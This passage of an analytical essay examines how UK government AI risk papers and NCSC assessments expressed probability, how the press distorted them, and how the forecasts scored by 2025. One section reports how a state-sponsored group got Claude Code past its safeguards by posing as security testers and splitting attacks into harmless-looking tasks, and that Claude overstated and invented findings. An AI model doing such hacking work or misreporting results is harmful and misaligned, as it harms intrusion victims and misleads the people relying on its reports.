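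The two reports of the speech differed more. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), a Press Association story, quoted Sunak's phrase "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and his remark about not losing sleep. It mentioned the insufficient evidence but left out the experts who thought the threat highly unlikely. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) also left them out. It replaced the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" with an ellipsis, so Sunak's only qualification to his warning about losing control seemed to be that he did not want to be "alarmist".

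The Independent's headline also changed the meaning of a statement by AI experts that Sunak had quoted. The experts had called for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can agree that governments should prioritise all three without thinking the risks are the same size.

In the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the Prime Minister. He quoted the words about superintelligence and extinction but none of the remarks about likelihood, although he described Sunak as balancing AI's gains against its risks. Computer Weekly, by contrast, quoted the reassurance at length.

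| Report | Evidence "insufficient" to rule out threat | Experts' low estimate | Sunak's "most unlikely" | "Losing sleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City AM | Yes | Yes, credited to the government's experts | Before the speech | Before the speech |
| The Journal | Yes | Yes, credited to many experts | Before the speech | Before the speech |
| LBC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | Yes | No | No | No |
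| Heale | No | No | No | No |

Journalists also mixed up the papers. The Independent credited the Government Office for Science with the forecast that AI would make scams, fraud and cyber attacks more frequent and sophisticated by 2025. The forecast comes from the generative AI assessment, which calls this "highly likely". The newspaper changed the term to "expected", which has no probability range. The Independent and The Journal both described the existential risk passage as based partly on UK intelligence. This is an understandable mistake, because the government's press release had used similar words about the publication as a whole, but the future risks paper describes its basis as desk research and conversations with experts. The paper also thanks officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, among many other departments, which shows some contact with the intelligence community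 but does not make the paper an intelligence assessment of human extinction.

Press coverage misrepresented the scenarios more than any other part of the papers. City AM reported that researchers "warn" of more severe cyber attacks and of terrorists trying to develop bioweapons, but both are events in one of the imagined futures for 2030. The Independent wrote that the government report suggested a "robot tax" might be needed. The closest passage in the paper is a question at the end of another scenario, about whether the tax system should respond to large gains from automation. Readers could not tell from the coverage that officials had deliberately left out the benign futures.

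The tone of the coverage seems to have changed after the summit. The Institute for Government said that driverless cars and possible cancer cures dominated prime-time news, and thought this would have felt like "a clear win" for Sunak.

### What researchers objected to

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* contains comments from 22 people, gathered for journalists. They are not a representative sample, and many were responding mainly to the speech.

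Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought the risks in the report were "not over-hyped". She argued that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near, because waiting for evidence of harm would mean acting too late. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, thought the papers summarised the research well. She considered extinction "far less likely" than disruption to jobs, another comparison without probabilities. Officials had cited a report Wheeler worked on and had consulted Liakata, but other contributors to the papers were critical, so these connections do not explain much of the two researchers' approval.

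Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, thought Sunak's talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction served only to distract from harms that were already happening. His criticism is about attention, so it could be right even if the risk of extinction is substantial. It applies more to Sunak's speech than to the future risks paper, which devotes at most eleven of its 132 numbered paragraphs to existential risk and possible ways to reduce it. Officials had taken a position close to Cook's in that paper, writing that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on today's harms would help prepare for some later ones.

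Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath also complained of distraction, and he gave a technical argument against the danger itself. Some researchers fear that language models will unexpectedly acquire dangerous skills as they grow. In research that officials had cited, he and his colleagues attributed most such "emergent" abilities to in-context learning (working out a task from a few examples in the prompt), combined with memory and skill with language. On this account, the models had no emergent reasoning, and simply making them larger was unlikely to produce it. He concluded that people could deploy them without worrying about hidden hazardous abilities or an existential threat.

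If he was right about the models of 2023, that would be a good reason to give a low probability of existential risk from those models. It would be a much weaker reason to do so for future systems, which the official sentence is about, because developers can change how they train models and what they connect them to. Officials had reported the dispute over emergence and listed autonomy, self-improvement and the ability to evade shutdown as the capabilities to watch for.

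Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected the summit to concentrate on "far-fetched long-term risks". He was relieved that the papers said more about known, near-term risks than he had feared, but he found far too little about the environment. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton also saw official thinking moving from existential risks to "more real risks" such as misuse. Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI works on controlling AI, had the opposite impression and said the discussion paper made "the bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Officials had called the likelihood controversial in the passage on loss of control, so how bold the claim is depends on how much one reads into "may".

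None of the 22 mentioned the yardstick or the lack of confidence ratings, and neither did the three further experts in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) or the five press reports in the table. No commentator in October or November 2023 seems to have published an examination of how the papers used these terms. Most of the reactions appeared within hours, the yardstick is on the last page of long documents, and scientists asked by a press office about a prime minister's speech will naturally talk about policy.

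Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer whom officials had thanked in the future risks paper, said that extrapolation often gives results no better than chance, and doubted that much could be gained from thinking about long-term risks without data. In PHIA's terms, this is an argument for low confidence rather than low probability, because without data the probability could be high or low. His colleague Matthias Holweg argued for a low probability, calling existential fears "misplaced" because AI was several stages of development away from such power and had no credible path to sentience. But sentience is not among the official paper's conditions for a dangerous system, which are control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and a way to defeat attempts to stop it.

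### When an unlikely catastrophe still matters

Wheeler and Sunak both assumed that a danger can deserve action even when it is improbable. The philosopher Huw Price defended the same idea that year against a Nature editorial that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Dismissing a risk of extinction therefore requires a far stronger case than keeping it under review, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm.

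Price offered commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about three such accidents a year and about 100,000 flights a day, that rate is roughly one in ten million flights. The top of the yardstick's range for "remote chance" is 500,000 times higher, so that term could describe a risk above or below Price's limit. A risk that is "highly unlikely" in the yardstick's sense would be at least a million times the limit.

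Price accepted that it was reasonable to worry that this principle would let anybody block anything by describing a large enough disaster, however fanciful. He thought the worry did not apply to AI because the probabilities that people were claiming were "very far from tiny". His answer depends on having some estimates, even if they are only rough ones from experts. It also leaves open how much a government should spend, so Cook could accept the principle and still think that extinction was getting too large a share of the attention.

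Price's main historical example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put it at about 1 in 100. Both figures would be described as a "remote chance" on the Probability Yardstick.

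## How the judgements to 2025 turned out, and what later assessments did

Three of the four dated judgements in the UK Government's generative AI assessment have outcomes clear enough to score. The assessment judged it unlikely that technological development would slow down, unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking, and highly unlikely that open-source models would overtake the leading commercial ones. None of the three had happened by the end of 2025, so it makes no difference whether the unclear deadlines meant the start or the end of that year. The fourth judgement, a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up fields such as quantum computing, is much harder to check because nobody knows how fast those fields would have moved without it.

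### The pace of progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the state of AI for governments, written with the help of more than 100 experts. It belongs to a series that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The report found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

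This shows that progress continued, but not quite that it did not slow down. The 2023 writers did not say how they would measure pace. On the programming measure, the length of task more than tripled in a year, so growth slowed only if it had been even faster before. Progress in the first stage of training alone might look less impressive, since Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly came from techniques that developers apply afterwards. But they also found that more computing power in the first stage still helped, and "technological development" surely includes both.

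### Automated hacking

The best evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to hack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

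The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to several copies of the model. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

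People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator worked for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, people supplied about 3–5% of the working time, whether the low ends of the ranges are compared or the high ends.

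That is close to full automation, and a more reckless group might have skipped the approvals. But the operators also had to check Claude's results, because it overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic describes these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If "fully automate computer hacking" means doing everything that human hackers do, AI was even further from it.

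Anthropic could see only how people used its own model, so someone may have run a more automated attack elsewhere without being caught. The company also has an interest in the subject, and argues in the same document that defenders need Claude, so its claim that the campaign was a "fundamental shift" should be treated with some caution. That interest is a weaker reason to doubt that people were still involved, because a fully automatic attack would have made a more dramatic story.

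Automation went further in 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. A week later, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced under another name in 2023. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the test was a simulated company network with no active defenders, and that a setup error gave the models extra starting access. These events don't count against a judgement that ran only to 2025, but they show how much its accuracy depended on that end date.

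### Open models, malware and synthetic media

The closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still led at the end of 2025, so the judgement on open-source models held too. The espionage campaign slightly supports it, because the hackers chose to deceive Claude when they could have run an open model unmonitored on their own computers. A smaller gap between open and closed models would have exposed a problem with the wording, because companies release some of the strongest open models, so a model can be both "open-source" and "commercial".

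On novel malware, the 2023 assessment said only that criminals were "less likely" to succeed, and gave no probability. Later evidence roughly fits this judgement. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation". The state group that Anthropic caught relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, though a state group's habits tell us only a little about criminals. "Novel" is also ambiguous. It could mean a program nobody had written before, which AI was probably producing for criminals by 2025, or a technique nobody had used before, which neither source describes.

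The claim that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 cannot be proved wrong, because "could" allows for any outcome. Measuring the proportion would still require choosing whether to count pages, posts or hours of viewing, and deciding whether an article polished by a chatbot is synthetic. Bengio and colleagues point out that even for harmful uses such as scams and blackmail, systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited. This makes it harder to check another 2023 judgement, that criminal use of AI would "highly likely" make scams more frequent and sophisticated. Scams that use AI are well documented, but it is hard to show how much AI has increased the number of scams.

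The 2023 papers gave no probability for attacks with AI-assisted biological weapons, so there is no forecast to score. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The precaution was sensible, but "could not rule out" gives as little information about probability here as it did in the 2023 statement on existential risk.

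### Scoring the judgements

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score probability forecasts in 1950. For a single yes-or-no forecast, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The yardstick gives ranges, but scoring requires a single number, so the table uses the midpoint of each range.

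| Judgement | Probability | By the end of 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological development slows down | 30% | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | 30% | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | 15% | Did not happen | 0.0225 |
| Developers release larger and better language models | 97.5% | Happened | 0.0006 |
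| Open-source models improve | 97.5% | Happened | 0.0006 |
| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware | None given | Unclear | None |
| Synthetic media "could" be a large share of content | None given | Unclear | None |

The three dated judgements have an average score of about 0.068, which is much better than guessing. The judgement on hacking would have scored 0.49 if hacking had become fully automatic. If an "almost certain" event had not happened, the score would have been 0.95.

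Near-certain claims usually score very well because they are easy to get right. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right can expect an average score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for events at 30% and 0.024 for events at 97.5%. The second score is almost nine times better, though both sets of forecasts are equally accurate. Adding ten successful claims as safe as "open-source models will improve" to the three dated judgements would lower the average from 0.068 to 0.016, but readers would learn almost nothing from claims they already believed. A fairer test would compare the papers' score with an informed outsider's score on the same questions.

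The three dated successes do not prove much, and a single miss would not have shown that "unlikely" was the wrong word. If the true probabilities were 30%, 30% and 15%, and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was about 42%. If all three had been remote chances at 2.5%, it was about 93%. The outcome therefore favours the lower probabilities by roughly two to one, which is weak evidence that the writers overestimated the chance of these events.

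The 2023 assessment has just two "unlikely" judgements, so anyone who wanted to know how well British analysts use the word in forecasts about AI would have to collect more from several assessments. The NCSC's are the obvious place to look. Of 20 independent events that analysts call "unlikely", about six should happen, whereas only one should if the true probability is 5%.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessments

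NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year forecast, came out three months after the October 2023 papers. It sets out the yardstick before the key judgements and states that NCSC uses it "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". "Highly likely" therefore has its yardstick meaning in the forecast, whereas in the discussion paper it might have had its everyday meaning. The forecast gives no confidence ratings.

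The analysts improved on the earlier assessment in two ways. They stated their main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period, and warned that such a breakthrough could change their view of malware. They also set a clear deadline, writing that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely "before 2025". Anthropic detected the espionage campaign almost nine months after that deadline. But "more advanced" is still vague, and elsewhere in the document the analysts went back to the ambiguous "to 2025".

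Their table of how much AI would help different attackers has its own scale for the size of the effect, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". But the entry for the most capable states' malware and other tools is "realistic possibility of uplift", which is a probability. Readers can't compare it with the "minimal uplift" the analysts expected for organised criminals, because it leaves out the size of the uplift, and a 45% chance of a large uplift might matter more than a tiny one that is certain.

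The cabinet minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 assessment as newly declassified intelligence, according to Tech Monitor. It too includes the yardstick but no confidence ratings, although PHIA had published its guidance on confidence two months earlier. The analysts may have rated their confidence in a classified version. They did warn that the subject was changing fast and that technical surprise was likely, much as the 2023 writers had.

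The NCSC analysts used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nearly twenty times, including repeats, and "unlikely" only once, about fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. That judgement resembles the 2023 one on hacking, with a later date and the added word "advanced". In the next sentence, they wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This is inconsistent, because "unlikely" leaves a 25–35% chance that attackers will not need to. The December 2026 test fell within the forecast's period, but it probably does not settle whether the forecast was right, because a simulated network without defenders is a poor substitute for a real attack.

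The assessment also uses "remote chance", the term missing from the 2023 list. The analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and concluded that there would almost certainly be a divide between well-protected systems and vulnerable ones. This is a good use of the scale, because the second probability follows from the first. They were less consistent about the consequences, writing in the key judgements that the divide makes "cyber security at scale" increasingly important, but in a heading in the body that AI is only "likely" to do so.

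In 2026 NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and the agency's annual review extended its forecasts to 2028. The review's most widely reported judgement was that it was "highly likely" that by 2028 somebody would hit critical national infrastructure with ransomware that relied on AI-powered malware. Analysts can check this much more easily than most of the 2023 judgements, since it specifies a kind of attack, a kind of target, a probability and a date. But the date is ambiguous. In early November 2026, "by 2028" could mean by the start of that year, about 14 months away, or by the end, about 26 months away. "By 2025" was ambiguous in the same way in October 2023. The headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, says "within two years", which favours the longer reading.

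That headline also says that the UK is "facing" AI-powered attacks, without giving a probability. Journalists varied in whether they kept the probability terms, as they had in 2023. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, kept "highly likely" for the ransomware judgement but dropped it from the forecast that China and Russia would routinely use AI in their cyber operations. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, kept it for both. In AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), the opening sentence has "will likely", which would lower the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%, while the headline has "will". Tech Monitor had made a bigger change the year before, when it reported that AI tools would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which the analysts had called almost certain.

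The agency's own summaries can also use probability terms loosely. According to the description of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. In January 2024 the analysts already thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. It would be strange if they had become less sure as evidence accumulated, so whoever wrote the description probably did not choose the term with the ranges in mind. The same description says that AI is "unlikely" to change these actors' goals fundamentally, which on the yardstick means about a 30% chance that it will.

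### Likelihood in the International AI Safety Report

Unlike the NCSC's analysts, Bengio and colleagues were summarising research on behalf of a large and varied group. Their report has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that backed it.

Their summary of progress up to 2030 is also cautious. They consider it "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These paths cover nearly everything that could happen, so the sentence will be true in 2030 whatever developers achieve. It has some value as a warning against planning for a single future, and they suggest that shortages of data or energy might cause a slowdown, or that AI might accelerate progress by speeding up AI research. But "plausible" could describe a chance of 5% or 60%, so it wouldn't help a minister decide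 how much to spend on each possibility.

In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio writes that the team used new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to give "more specific scenarios and forecasts". UK officials did something similar in 2023, when they cited surveys on when human-level AI might arrive and built scenarios for 2030. This approach lets a report include estimates without presenting them as the shared judgement of everyone involved.

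The 2023 discussion paper recommended research "regardless of likelihood". Probabilities matter more to the purpose of the series as Bengio and colleagues describe it. They write that understanding the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires at least a rough idea of the likelihood.

### A proposal for standard terms

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, August 2024) urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for probability, especially in public. The post appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers discuss their work. It argued that many people who disagree with the researchers about AI risk are honestly confused, and that clearer language would help them. Egg Syntax thought that numbers were often better still, but that writers would keep using words.

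The proposed terms are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has used defined terms since the 1990s on an equally controversial subject. Their ranges overlap, since "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%, while "unlikely" means 0–33% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Long use does not show that the public understands the terms, and the readers Ho and colleagues tested mostly did not.

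One commenter pointed out that the UK government already had the Probability Yardstick, which national security publications use very consistently. The commenter said it has spread to other departments because civil servants change jobs and security officials often review documents before release. The commenter added that it has fewer terms for extreme probabilities but that its ranges do not overlap, and did not know which scale would suit AI safety better.

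Egg Syntax preferred the climate panel's terms because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that its probability is between 56% and 70%. This is reasonable for risks, since a researcher may be able to defend only a minimum or maximum probability. But overlapping ranges are harder to score. Under the panel's definition, "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" would cover every probability from 0% to 33%, and if hackers did automate it, the writers could say they had meant 33%, whereas the yardstick's "unlikely" commits them to at least 25%.

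The panel's scale handles rare catastrophes a little better, because it can separate a risk below 1% from one of 4%, but it still can't separate one in a hundred from one in a million. *AIS terminology proposal* acknowledges that AI researchers sometimes need more extreme estimates than the scale allows, and says they should probably give those as numbers. One commenter suggested putting the range or a single figure in brackets after every term, so that readers would not need to know the scale.
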